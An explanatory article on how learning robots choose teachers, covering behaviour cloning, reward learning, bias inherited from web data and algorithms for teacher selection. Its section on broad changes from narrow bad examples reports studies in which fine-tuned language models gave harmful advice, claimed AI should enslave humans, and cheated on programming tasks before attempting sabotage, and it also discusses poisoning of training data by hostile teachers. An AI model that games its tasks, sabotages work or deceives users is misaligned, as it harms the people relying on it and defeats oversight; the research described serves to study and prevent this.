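# How learning robots should choose their teachers and learning situations, and how they can avoid imitating harm

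## Learning robots and their teachers

A learning robot is one whose behaviour changes with data or experience, before or after its owner starts using it. Much of that data comes from people. Someone may steer the robot's arm through a task, praise or correct the robot, tell it what to do, or do the task in front of a camera. Software then turns the record of this into behaviour. The word "teacher" covers any source a robot learns from in this way, whether a person, a recorded video or another machine.

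Engineers teach robots because they cannot specify everything in advance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots outside the factory meet more situations and combinations of tasks than any designer can list. But a robot that learns from people also picks up their clumsy, prejudiced or cruel behavior, along with habits that are right only in other settings. Four fields work on this problem: developmental robotics, which models robot learning on child development; imitation learning, which trains robots on recorded examples of a task; reward learning, which infers people's goals from their actions; and machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave.

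An example is a household robot that has two arms with simple two-fingered grippers and fetches and hands over things in the kitchen. Its teachers are its adult owner, the owner's young child, and a visitor staying for a week. The owner hands knives over handle first. The child tries to do the same but sometimes drops the knife. The visitor hands knives over blade first. The robot has recordings of all three people, and none is labeled as a mistake.

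### Ways of teaching a robot

In teaching by remote control, the teacher moves a controller or a second pair of arms and the robot's arms follow. The robot's own cameras and joint sensors record the task, so the demonstration (a recorded example of a task being done) already fits the robot's body. The teacher can also move the robot by hand. *Self discovery enables robot social cognition* (Kaipa, Bongard and Meltzoff, 2010) describes an experiment by Nyuwa, Katagami and Nitta in which 40 people taught Sony's robot dog AIBO to walk by holding and moving its two front legs. Their teaching styles differed. The software grouped their recordings, averaged each group, and chose among the averages by how far the dog got and how hard the steps jarred its body.

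Learning by watching is easier for the teacher but harder for the robot. In a 1997 experiment by Schaal, which Kaipa and colleagues also describe, a robot arm learned to balance a pole in a single trial after observing a person do it for 30 seconds. The cameras tracked only the pole, using two coloured markings on it. Billard and Schaal later tracked the person instead, using a sensor suit that recorded 35 joint movements, and a simulated humanoid reproduced the motion of the person's arm drawing figures of eight. Recorded video requires even less of the teachers, who may not know that a robot will ever learn from them.

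A robot can learn from feedback or spoken instruction without any example of the task. With feedback, the robot acts and the teacher scores the result or picks the better of two attempts. From this, the robot can learn that it handed over a knife badly, but not what a good handover looks like. An instruction such as "handle first" supplies that information, if the robot can connect the words to the right end of the knife.

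### Policies, behaviour cloning and reward learning

What the robot ends up with, in most of this work, is a policy: a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In symbols,

$$a = \pi(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation as the sensors register it, $a$ is the action and $\pi$ is the policy. Today the rule is usually a neural network. Gammelli and colleagues give vision-language-action models as a prominent example. These are large networks that take in camera images and an instruction and put out robot actions.

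Imitation learning means training a policy from demonstrations. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, notes that in its simplest form this is ordinary supervised learning, the fitting of a model to labelled examples. That simplest form is behaviour cloning. The recordings supply pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the teacher took in it, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to

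$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action. The sum grows as the policy gets better at predicting the teacher, and it has no term for whether the teacher was right. Suppose that 30 of 100 recorded handovers are the visitor's and that nothing in the images sets them apart from the rest. The policy that fits best then offers the blade in 30 percent of handovers.

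Reward learning goes a step behind the action. It looks for a reward function $R$, a score for actions or outcomes that states what to aim at, and the robot then acts to score well. The usual assumption is that teachers tend to choose what scores higher, but not without fail:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(s,a')}}$$

The rationality parameter, $\beta$, expresses how reliably a teacher's choices follow the reward function. If offering the handle first scores 1 and offering the blade first scores 0, a teacher with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random and offers the handle half the time, while a teacher with $\beta = 1$ offers it 73 percent of the time and one with $\beta = 3$ offers it 95 percent of the time. In principle, accounting for $\beta$ lets a robot learn what its teacher is aiming for even when the teacher falls short of it. But $\beta$ and $R$ enter the formula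 only as a product, so different combinations can fit the same behavior. A teacher who offers the blade half the time might be completely unreliable or might not care which end comes first, and the formula fits both equally well.

### Whom, when, what and how to imitate

All these methods start from recordings that somebody has already chosen. In *The Agent-Based Perspective on Imitation*, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) treated imitation more broadly, as the behaviour of an autonomous agent in relation to its environment, including other agents. Such an agent must decide whom to imitate, when, what and how. In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn add a fifth question to these four, how to evaluate whether an imitation succeeded.

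*Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, by Breazeal and Scassellati, describes a man who sets a glass jar down near a robot and begins to unscrew the lid, pausing to wipe his brow and glance at the robot. The robot must decide whether the man is a good model to imitate, and whether to copy him now or do something else, such as recharge its batteries. It must also work out which of his actions to copy. The twisting hand matters to the task, the glance matters only to the teaching, and wiping his brow matters to neither. The robot then has to turn the movement of a human arm into commands for its own motors. Finally, it needs a way to judge whether it has succeeded, including whether getting the lid off by smashing the jar would count.

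Early experimenters mostly answered these questions for the robot. Breazeal and Scassellati list the simplifications: white objects on a black background, a single demonstrator who is always in view and always performing the right task, and an assumption that any time and place is suitable for copying. They themselves assumed a teacher who wants to help and adjusts the lesson to the learner. They acknowledged that this limits how far their results apply to less constrained settings, and they called learning under indifferent or adversarial conditions very difficult. Eight years later, Kaipa and colleagues found that most studies still avoided the question of "whom to imitate" by fixing one agent as demonstrator and another as imitator.

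### The correspondence problem

Working out how to imitate is hard even with a perfect teacher, because the robot's body differs from the teacher's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. In *What is an Appropriate Theory of Imitation for a Robot Learner?*, Saunders, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn ask whether an imitator facing this problem should match the goal (start the car) or the action (turn the key).

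Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, made this exact. A correspondence pairs states of the teacher with states of the learner, and sequences of the teacher's actions with sequences of the learner's. To count as one, it must meet a single condition: if both start in paired states and carry out paired actions, they end in paired states. The pairing need not be one to one, and it need not cover the whole body. The dolphins in Louis Herman's experiments matched a trainer's raised legs with their tails. For a given demonstration, the learner tries to keep the total mismatch small:

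$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(\text{teacher's step } i,\ \text{learner's step } i)$$

What the learner copies depends on what the measure $d$ counts. If $d$ counts only actions, the result is mimicry, in which the learner copies the movement regardless of the outcome. If $d$ counts only the states that the actions bring about, the result is emulation, in which the learner reaches the same outcome by its own means. The number of steps $k$ sets how closely the learner follows the teacher along the way, and with $k = 1$ only the end result matters. Many animal researchers use "imitation" only when both movement and goal match, while in robotics "imitation learning" covers both mimicry and emulation.

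Alissandrakis and colleagues studied the effect of these choices with simulated chess pieces, which share a board but move differently. If a queen moves one square straight ahead, a knight needs three moves to reach the same square, so it can match the end point but not the path. A bishop can never reach that square because it always stays on squares of one colour. The researchers found that changing the measure could drastically alter the character of the resulting behaviour.

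A robot that mimics its owner in the kitchen can injure someone. When handing over a knife, the owner pinches the back of the blade and holds out the handle. The robot's gripper cannot hold thin steel securely, so it takes the knife by the handle. If it then mimics the sweep of the owner's arm, it presents the blade, even though it has faithfully copied a careful person's movement. A robot that emulates the owner would look for a way to get the handle into the other person's hand, perhaps by laying the knife on the table and turning it round. But emulation is also risky because the robot may reach the right result by means that no teacher would have used, as with the smashed jar.

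### Four kinds of unsuitable teacher, and the wrong context

"Bad teacher" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

An unskilled teacher tries to do the right thing but does it badly, like the child who drops the knife. Nguyen observes that a teacher can perform well for some outcomes and poorly for others. The same child may be the best available teacher of where the toys go, which a single grade for each person would not show.

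A differently built teacher, such as the owner with the pinched blade, may do the task perfectly but in a way that does not work for the robot's body. Kaipa and colleagues built a robot that tests for this problem. The learner, a crawling robot with two joints, first works out the structure of its own body by moving and sensing the effects. It then watches a candidate teacher through a pair of cameras and builds a rough simulation of that body too. Finally, it searches for a controller that makes its model of itself reproduce the teacher's motion, and accepts the teacher if it finds one. In trials with two physical teacher robots, one built like the learner and one not, the learner told them apart. The team defined an appropriate teacher as the one the learner could learn from most efficiently, so the test does not check whether the behaviour is worth learning, and a malicious robot with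 the right kind of body would pass.

A badly motivated teacher has the skill and a suitable body but acts on aims the robot should not adopt. The visitor, for example, may want to get rid of the knife quickly and leave it to others to avoid being cut. His handovers are smooth and fast, so a robot that ranks teachers by fluency would place him above the child.

A hostile teacher wants the robot to do harm and teaches it with that aim, like a visitor who offers the blade because the robot is recording. Deliberately placing harmful examples in a learner's training data is called poisoning. A selfish visitor behaves much the same whether or not a robot is present, but a hostile one can adapt to the owner's checks, for instance by giving fifty faultless demonstrations before a harmful one.

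Alternatively, the visitor may have done nothing wrong. He may have been passing the knife to the robot, whose metal gripper can safely close on a blade, and sensibly kept his own hand on the handle. The harm comes when the robot repeats the gesture towards the child. The robot has then followed a good teacher in the wrong context, where context means the features of a situation (place, people, roles, purpose) that decide whether a behaviour is appropriate. The robot could make the same mistake after watching the owner slide a knife blade first into the knife block. If it stopped learning from either of them, it would lose a sound lesson and still not have learned who or what was receiving the knife. Breazeal and Scassellati distinguished the two issues, noting that not every human is a good model at all times and that imitation may suit only certain circumstances.

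On camera, all of these cases can look alike: a blade moves towards whoever is receiving it.

### Teacher choice as a question of ethics

Kaipa's team judged teachers by efficiency. Malle (2015), a psychologist at Brown University, raised the ethical question early on in an essay on the film *Chappie*, in which a helpless robot learns quickly from the people around it, including a group of criminals. Malle argued that robots free to learn anything in any surroundings could as easily become bullies as saints. He also imagined one teacher telling the robot to share and another telling it to steal, and asked which was legitimate. He answered that the question should be put to the community at large. A teacher therefore needs legitimacy as well as the right skill, build and motive, since the visitor could be deft and kind and still have no standing to decide how the robot treats the owner's child.

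Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) raised the issue from a machine learning perspective, remarking that a learning agent must determine whose feedback to incorporate. They proposed that machines learn what is socially acceptable from people's reactions to them, which makes everyone who reacts a potential teacher. In *From social interaction to ethical AI*, a University of Oxford talk on the same theme, the speaker argued that designers cannot vet a machine that changes through contact with people after its release in the way they vet other products. The manufacturer can test the household robot thoroughly before it leaves the factory, but those tests cannot cover what the robot learns from the visitor a year later.

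## How harmful behaviour passes from teacher to robot

A robot can learn harmful behaviour from the demonstrations people record for it, or from the web data its neural network was first trained on. A few bad examples may also change a model's behaviour far beyond the task they came from, though the evidence comes from models that produce text, not robots.

### What behaviour cloning optimises

Behaviour cloning starts from a reasonable aim. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, derive its training formula from the wish that the robot's policy $\pi_\theta$ should match $\pi^*$, the policy that the teacher means to convey. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

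$$D_{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_\theta) = C - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the situations and actions of an ideal teacher, and $C$ does not depend on the robot's policy. To shrink the mismatch, training has to make the ideal action $a^*$ as probable as possible in each situation $s$.

But nobody has a list of ideal actions. Engineers substitute the recorded actions, which gives the sum from the introduction to behaviour cloning, here with a weight $w$ on each term and the sign reversed so that training minimises it:

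$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad w(s,a) = 1$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings. Sagheb and Losey compare methods by the weight $w$ they give each action, where 1 means the robot should copy the action and 0 means it should ignore it. Behaviour cloning gives every recorded action a weight of 1, so the visitor's example with the blade counts as much as the owner's with the handle. Information about who was right has to come from the choice of recordings or a different $w$.

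The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most vision-language-action models (VLAs) train on the same objective. The only difference is that their policy also depends on a written instruction. This does not help with the knife, because "hand over the knife" describes the owner's recordings and the visitor's equally well. Larger datasets are also harder to check. Open X-Embodiment, which many of these models learn from, combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot, far more than one person could watch.

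### The knife handovers, calculated

Suppose the robot has 100 recordings of knife handovers in similar scenes. In 80, the teacher turns the handle towards the receiver (0°). In the other 20, all from the visitor, the blade points at the receiver (180°). The robot has to learn which angle to use.

One common way to train it is to have the policy output a single angle $x$ and to penalise the squared distance from each recorded angle. (The formula above reduces to this when the policy can express only one preferred angle with a bell-shaped spread of fixed width.) The average penalty is

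$$E(x) = 0.8\,x^2 + 0.2\,(180 - x)^2$$

and it is smallest at the mean of the recordings:

$$x = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 180 = 36$$

No one showed the robot an angle of 36°, but the penalty there is 5,184, lower than the 6,480 at 0°. Training would therefore move a policy that already offered the handle correctly, at 0°, away from that angle.

Averaging works well when a teacher makes small errors in carrying out the intended action. Sagheb and Losey treat each demonstrated action as the ideal action plus an error. If the child aims for 0° and wobbles ten degrees to either side, the errors cancel and the robot ends up steadier than its teacher. But the visitor who demonstrated 180° had a different intention from the child, and the average of the two may serve neither. Sagheb and Losey therefore recommend their method, which lets the robot make small corrections to recorded actions, for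 teachers who share an intent.

Newer policies can avoid the strange average. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Li and colleagues describe it as better than regression at representing data in which teachers do several distinct things. If it learned the knife data perfectly, it would offer the blade one time in five, as the teachers did. Over ten handovers, the chance of offering the blade at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. The robot would imitate its teachers more faithfully, because it would hand over knives only in ways they showed it, but it probably wouldn't be safer.

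The robot could instead do whatever is most common in the recordings. That removes the visitor's habit here, but only because he is outnumbered. Sagheb and Losey point out that an earlier method based on this idea falls short when most of the data is poor.

| Blade-first share of recordings | Squared error | Sampling from the learned distribution | Always the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36° | blade 1 time in 5 | handle |
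| 40% | 72° | blade 2 times in 5 | handle |
| 60% | 108° | blade 3 times in 5 | blade |

These figures assume that nothing in the camera images distinguishes the visitor's recordings from the rest. If something does, the policy can use it to decide when to imitate him, even if it is irrelevant to the task. For example, if the visitor recorded most of his handovers with the child as receiver, the best-fitting policy would offer the blade mainly to the child, and a test with adult receivers would miss the problem.

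### How small errors accumulate

A robot can also do harm after learning from a faultless teacher. A handover takes many small actions, and each one changes what the robot sees next. If the gripper closes a few millimetres too far along the handle, the knife may tilt. The owner's recordings never showed a tilted knife, so the robot has no example to follow, and a poor choice of action will tilt the knife further.

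*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that imitation learning reproduces only the behaviour in the demonstrations, and that the policy's actions become unreliable in situations the data does not cover. A robot's mistake also changes the situation it faces next, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a wrong label on one photograph does not alter the next photograph.

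A simple model shows how fast this can grow. Suppose that at each step the policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of slipping into a situation outside the recordings, and that it never finds its way back. For a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of steps spent off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping, a task of 100 steps has about 5 bad steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has about 19. Twice the length brings nearly four times the trouble. If the robot recovered from each slip immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. The model is pessimistic, since real policies do sometimes recover, but it explains why a robot can predict its teacher's next action almost perfectly and still fail at long tasks.

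A set of recordings can contain only good behaviour and still teach a robot poorly, because skilled teachers tend not to show how to recover from mistakes. The owner rarely lets the knife tilt, so the robot rarely sees how to straighten it. One remedy is to let the robot act while a person records what they would have done in its place, so that the lessons cover the robot's own mistakes. Another is to vary the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues tested this on a physical arm with obstacles in its usual path and a safety filter, software that changes an action when it would cause a collision. The filter's corrections pushed the robot into unfamiliar situations, and it then failed the task. With the same number of demonstrations but a wider range of successful paths, the rate of safe completions rose from 0 to as much as 90 percent.

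### Patterns inherited from web data

The household robot may start with habits that none of its three teachers has. Developers usually build a VLA on a model already trained on images, captions and text from the web. Li and colleagues warn that this earlier training exposes the model to the biases and harmful content of its sources. Developers then typically freeze the part that interprets images, or adjust it only slightly, to preserve what it learned. Demonstrations of tidy kitchen work may therefore not remove the associations the model learned from the web.

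The best-known study of this, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022), predates most current VLAs. It examined CLIPort, an imitation-learning system that places objects according to written commands. CLIPort relies on CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions from the internet. CLIPort's developers trained the system to handle objects on a table but left CLIP unchanged.

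The researchers ran the system in simulation. In each trial, two blocks lay near a robot arm, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 subjects had classified their own race and sex. The robot received a command of the form "pack the [description] block in the brown box" and could take up to three actions. The 62 commands, tested over 1.3 million trials, used descriptions that included "person", "doctor", "criminal" and various slurs. Nearly all the commands required a judgement that no photograph can support, so the researchers considered refusal the right response.

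The robot did nothing in only 33 percent of the relevant trials. The researchers pointed out that an arm with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100 percent. Across all commands, the robot boxed blocks with women's faces about 42 percent of the time and blocks with men's faces about 49 percent of the time. Differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of race and gender groups were statistically significant, but with so many trials even tiny differences would be, so their size is more informative. The widest gap, between Black women and Asian men, was almost 12 percentage points.

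Compared with the neutral command for a "person block", the robot chose Black men about 10 percent more often when told to pick a "criminal block", and Latino men about 10 percent more often for a "janitor block". It chose women of every group less often for "doctor", and Black women and Latinas more often for "homemaker". The robot drew on the same collection of faces for every command, so lighting or contrast could explain a general preference for some faces, but a shift between commands has to come from the words. CLIP is the obvious source of that shift, since the robot's training in moving tabletop objects gave it no reason to connect a face with crime.

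The experiment covered one system, used racial categories from the United States and involved no physical robot. It also tested tasks that few owners would give a robot. Still, it showed that an association from the web can persist through robot training and determine which object an arm picks up.

Later tests examined large language models (LLMs) that plan a robot's actions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave several models tasks such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to stand to someone, and planning rescues or help at home, while varying the description of the person involved. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". The researchers also asked the models to assess dangerous or unlawful instructions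 in everyday language. In some responses, a model accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. According to Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

The study tested only on-screen answers, and a robot would still have to be able to carry out the tasks a planner approved. Developers have also replaced many of the models of that period. But the study's tasks are much closer to a home robot's work than sorting photographs of strangers is. The study also shows that a model can treat people fairly and still agree to an instruction that nobody should follow.

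The evidence for VLAs themselves is thinner. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) tested robot agents on 2,127 task instances and found marked bias both in VLAs and in systems where a separate vision-language model does the planning. These biases concerned the colour of objects and the position of the camera, not social groups, but they still matter for safety, since a robot that handles a knife well when seen from one angle may handle it badly when seen from another. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) did examine social bias, in five vision-language models of the kind that can underlie a VLA. All five showed bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, and the least biased scored 98 on a scale where 0 means no bias. However, those models only answered questions about pictures. No published test appears to have checked whether a VLA treats people differently according to race or gender. It is reasonable to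 expect some effect, but its size is unknown.

### Broad changes from narrow bad examples

In behaviour cloning, the visitor's recordings will probably affect knife handovers and perhaps similar tasks, such as passing scissors. Research on language models raises the more worrying possibility that training on one kind of bad behaviour could make a model behave worse in general.

Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper of the same title. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a small set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a broader set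 of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

A control model trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Neither did a model trained on the original insecure code after the researchers rewrote the requests so that users asked for it for a security class. Only the apparent reason for writing the code differed, so the model that changed seems to have learned something like willingness to deceive a user, rather than skill at writing bad code.

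Other groups have reproduced the effect with different training material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then attempted sabotage. The researchers could reduce this spread from cheating to other harmful behaviour by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

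The leading explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on deceptive answers makes it more likely to imitate malicious writers in all contexts, because that is a simple way to account for the examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found support for this inside GPT-4o. One pattern of internal activity was associated with toxic characters in text, and strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced misaligned answers. A complementary explanation is that training finds a general change more easily than a narrow one, because the narrow change must also encode where the bad behaviour stops.

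*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a related loss of safety in models that take in images as well as text, which are closer to robotics than text-only models. Emergent misalignment has so far been found in language models and vision-language models, but nobody appears to have shown it in a robot policy.

It may not carry over to robots. A small policy trained only on camera images and joint angles has read nothing about malicious characters, so under the leading explanation it has nothing to generalise to. A VLA does contain a language model, but its language is only loosely linked to its movements. *RoboAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) built VLAs on several models that had extra training in reasoning about physical tasks. Of these, RoboBrain 2.0 had the best reasoning scores, but it led to the worst robot performance of all the models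 compared. If better reasoning in language does not reliably improve a robot's performance, worse values in language might not reliably affect its behaviour either.

That loose link between reasoning and movement is a weak safeguard, though, because developers are trying to tighten it. Kim and colleagues rewarded their model for reasoning that led to accurate movements, which more than doubled performance on a physical robot compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A tighter link could carry bad tendencies into movement along with good ones. Robots whose plans come directly from a language model are already more exposed, since fine-tuning the planner on bad examples would closely resemble the experiments that produced the effect.

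A direct test on a VLA would be fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on blade-first handovers to people and another on the same movements to a metal gripper, much as Betley and colleagues varied the reason for the insecure code. They would then give both copies unrelated tasks, such as carrying a hot pan past a child, and compare how carefully each one acts.

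## Choosing the most skilled teacher

A robot that knew what each of its teachers was good at could ask the right person, or give that person's recordings more weight than behaviour cloning does. Infants seem to do something similar. In research that Nguyen cites, they preferred to learn from reliable people. But a household robot has to estimate its teachers' skills, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in the information they need at the start.

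### Asking whoever helps most

The most direct approach is to let the robot try its teachers and track how much it improves. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a 2012 algorithm of this kind, SGIM-ACTS (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy). The robot learns to produce a range of outcomes, such as a ball landing at any of many distances. Its competence at an outcome is how close it can get to producing that outcome.

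The robot can practise alone, mimic a teacher's movements or emulate a teacher's results. Each combination of a method and a teacher counts as a separate strategy, so three teachers give seven strategies. Learning then proceeds in episodes:

1. The robot picks a goal and a strategy, which also settles whom to ask.
2. If the strategy involves a teacher, the robot requests a demonstration. When mimicking, it gets the one whose outcome lies closest to its goal. When emulating, it adopts the demonstrated outcome as its new goal.
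3. It measures its competence at the goal.
4. It tries a fixed number of movements. When mimicking, these are small random variations on the teacher's movement. Otherwise the robot searches for its own way to the goal.
5. It updates its record of which movements lead to which outcomes, and measures its competence again.

Progress is the difference between the two competence scores, adjusted for the number of movements and squashed into a limited range. The robot's interest in using strategy $\sigma$ for a region $R$ of possible outcomes is

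$$\text{interest}_R(\sigma) = \frac{\text{mean recent progress in } R \text{ with } \sigma}{\kappa(\sigma)}$$

where $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the cost of the strategy, for example in a teacher's time or patience.

The robot divides outcomes into regions so that it can judge each teacher separately for different kinds of outcome. It starts with a single region of all outcomes. Once it has made more than a set number of attempts in a region with the same strategy (ten in the experiment), it splits the region in two. It generates several random cuts and keeps the one that maximises the product of the two parts' sizes and the difference in interest between them. This favours cuts that separate outcomes where a strategy helps from those where it doesn't, without creating tiny regions.

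The robot switches at random between three modes to choose its next goal and strategy. In 5 percent of episodes, it picks both at random. In 70 percent, it picks a region and strategy with a probability that rises with their interest, then picks a random goal in that region. In the remaining 25 percent, it picks the region and strategy the same way but sets a goal near the one it has performed worst on.

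Suppose the household robot is learning to load the dishwasher, and treat this as a single region. Recent lessons from the owner brought a mean progress of 0.4, practice alone brought 0.15, and lessons from the child brought 0.1. If a lesson has a cost of 2 and practice has a cost of 1, dividing progress by cost gives interest values of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. The algorithm subtracts the lowest value from each before turning them into probabilities, so when it follows interest the robot asks the owner 60 percent of the time, practises alone 40 percent of the time and never asks the child. If progress from the owner's lessons then falls to 0.2 because the robot has learned most of what the owner can show it, the owner's share drops to 33 percent and practice rises to 67 percent. The owner's share drops even though the owner is as skilled as before, because interest measures how much a teacher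 is helping now.

### Three teachers and a ball

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested the algorithm on a simulated arm with one joint. Fourteen numbers defined each movement, seven for accelerations and seven for how long each lasted. The arm had to learn to throw a ball to various distances and heights, with a wall in the way, and to place it at various angles. Placing was harder because the arm had to come almost to a stop first.

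The three teachers were sets of computer-generated demonstrations. Teacher 1 could throw but not place. Teacher 2 was an expert at placing. Teacher 3 was equally good, but the robot misread two of the fourteen numbers describing each demonstrated movement as their opposites, which simulated a difference between the robot's body and the teacher's. Asking for help carried twice the penalty of practising alone.

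Over 8,000 actions, the robot ended up with lower errors than robots that used random movements, solitary practice, or one way of learning from one teacher throughout. For placing, it seldom asked Teacher 1. It mimicked Teacher 2's movements but mostly avoided mimicking Teacher 3's, and it emulated the two teachers' results about equally often. The household robot would likewise need to learn to pursue its owner's results without copying the pinch grip.

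For throwing, the robot relied slightly more on its own practice, which worked well from early on. Its share of self-directed practice grew steadily through the experiment, and it spent more and more of its time on placing. Some of that independence results from the penalties the researchers arbitrarily assigned to lessons and practice. If the penalty for a lesson is twice that for practice, a lesson has to produce twice as much progress to be rated equally.

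The teachers in this experiment were easier to tell apart than people are, since each was either expert or useless at a given kind of task and performed consistently. Nguyen and Oudeyer called for tests with physical robots and ordinary users. Such robots could put people at risk, because the robot finds out that a teacher is bad by trying what the teacher shows. This is safe with a simulated ball, but when a robot is learning to hand over knives, each trial means handing a knife to someone. The robot also never entirely stops asking a bad teacher, because it sometimes chooses a strategy at random. With seven strategies, it will still pick any given one this way in about 0.7 percent of episodes.

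Later work tested related algorithms on harder tasks. *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?* describes SGIM-IM, an algorithm that decides when to ask for help and whom to ask, and reports that the algorithm chose well in an air hockey game. Nguyen describes an experiment in which one teacher gave varied demonstrations and another kept repeating a few. The teacher's quality did not affect the performance of a robot that chose its own strategies, but it did affect that of a robot that chose at random.

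*Robots Learn Increasingly Complex Tasks with Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2022) describes a further successor, SGIM-PB, in which the robot can ask a teacher for a movement but can also ask for a way to break the task into two simpler ones. Nguyen reports that an industrial robot arm, both in simulation and on the physical machine, learned to ask for movements when the task was simple and for breakdowns when it had several stages. It imitated mostly at the beginning and then practised more on its own, as the earlier simulated arm had done.

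A robot can also choose teachers by criteria other than progress. Nguyen writes that in 2007 Shon and colleagues were the first to let a learning agent decide whom to imitate, using a system of payments. A 2024 method by Liu and colleagues compares estimates of how well each teacher's own policy would perform. This could spare the robot some bad lessons, but it needs a reward signal to make those estimates.

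### Learning from people's preferences

SGIM-ACTS works only if the robot can measure its own success. A robot can measure where a ball lands, but not how much worse it is to drop a knife than to leave it on the table. In reward learning, people make judgments like that by comparing two options, and some people answer more reliably than others.

The usual model is the choice rule from the introduction to reward learning, applied to two options $a$ and $b$:

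$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(a) - U(b))}}$$

$U$ is the utility of an option, the score the reward function gives it, and $\beta$ is the teacher's rationality parameter. If the utility of $a$ is higher by 1, a teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 62 percent of the time and a teacher with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95 percent of the time. Bigger differences are easier to judge, so if the utility of $a$ is higher by 4, even the teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 88 percent of the time.

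*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that most systems apply this rule as if one teacher had given all the answers. It cites three language-model projects that did so even though annotators and researchers disagreed in 23 to 37 percent of cases. It also cites a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single teacher of this kind can represent a mixed group.

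For example, suppose half the answers come from someone choosing at random and half from a teacher with $\beta = 3$. At a gap of 1, the group is right 73 percent of the time, which looks like a single teacher with $\beta$ close to 1. At a gap of 5, that single teacher would be right 99 percent of the time, but the group is right only about 75 percent of the time, the most it can reach at any gap. A robot that assumed a single teacher would conclude from the 75 percent that the options were much closer in value than they are.

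### When the less reliable teacher is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a robot often should not ask the teacher with the highest $\beta$, because a teacher's mistakes carry information about how far apart two options are.

Suppose the household robot can either hand over a knife handle first or lay it on the table. People prefer the handover, but the robot drops the knife in one attempt out of ten. If laying the knife on the table has a utility of 0, a successful handover 1, and a dropped knife $-x$, then attempting the handover has an average utility of $0.9 - 0.1x$, so the robot should try it only if $x$ is below 9. The robot therefore needs to know how much worse dropping the knife is than laying it on the table, not just that it is worse.

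A perfectly reliable owner asked to choose between a knife on the table and a knife on the floor always picks the table, whether $x$ is 5 or 20, so the robot can't learn the value of $x$ from that choice. A child with $\beta = 0.1$ would pick the table 62 percent of the time if $x$ is 5 and 88 percent of the time if $x$ is 20. The robot could probably tell which value is correct from a few dozen of the child's answers.

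The owner is still the better person to ask at first, when the robot doesn't know which option people prefer. One answer from the owner settles that, while one from the child is little better than a coin toss. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the value of asking different teachers. If the robot was very unsure, or had no idea which option was better, the most reliable teacher was the most informative. Once it was fairly confident how the options ranked, it learned more from a teacher with a lower $\beta$.

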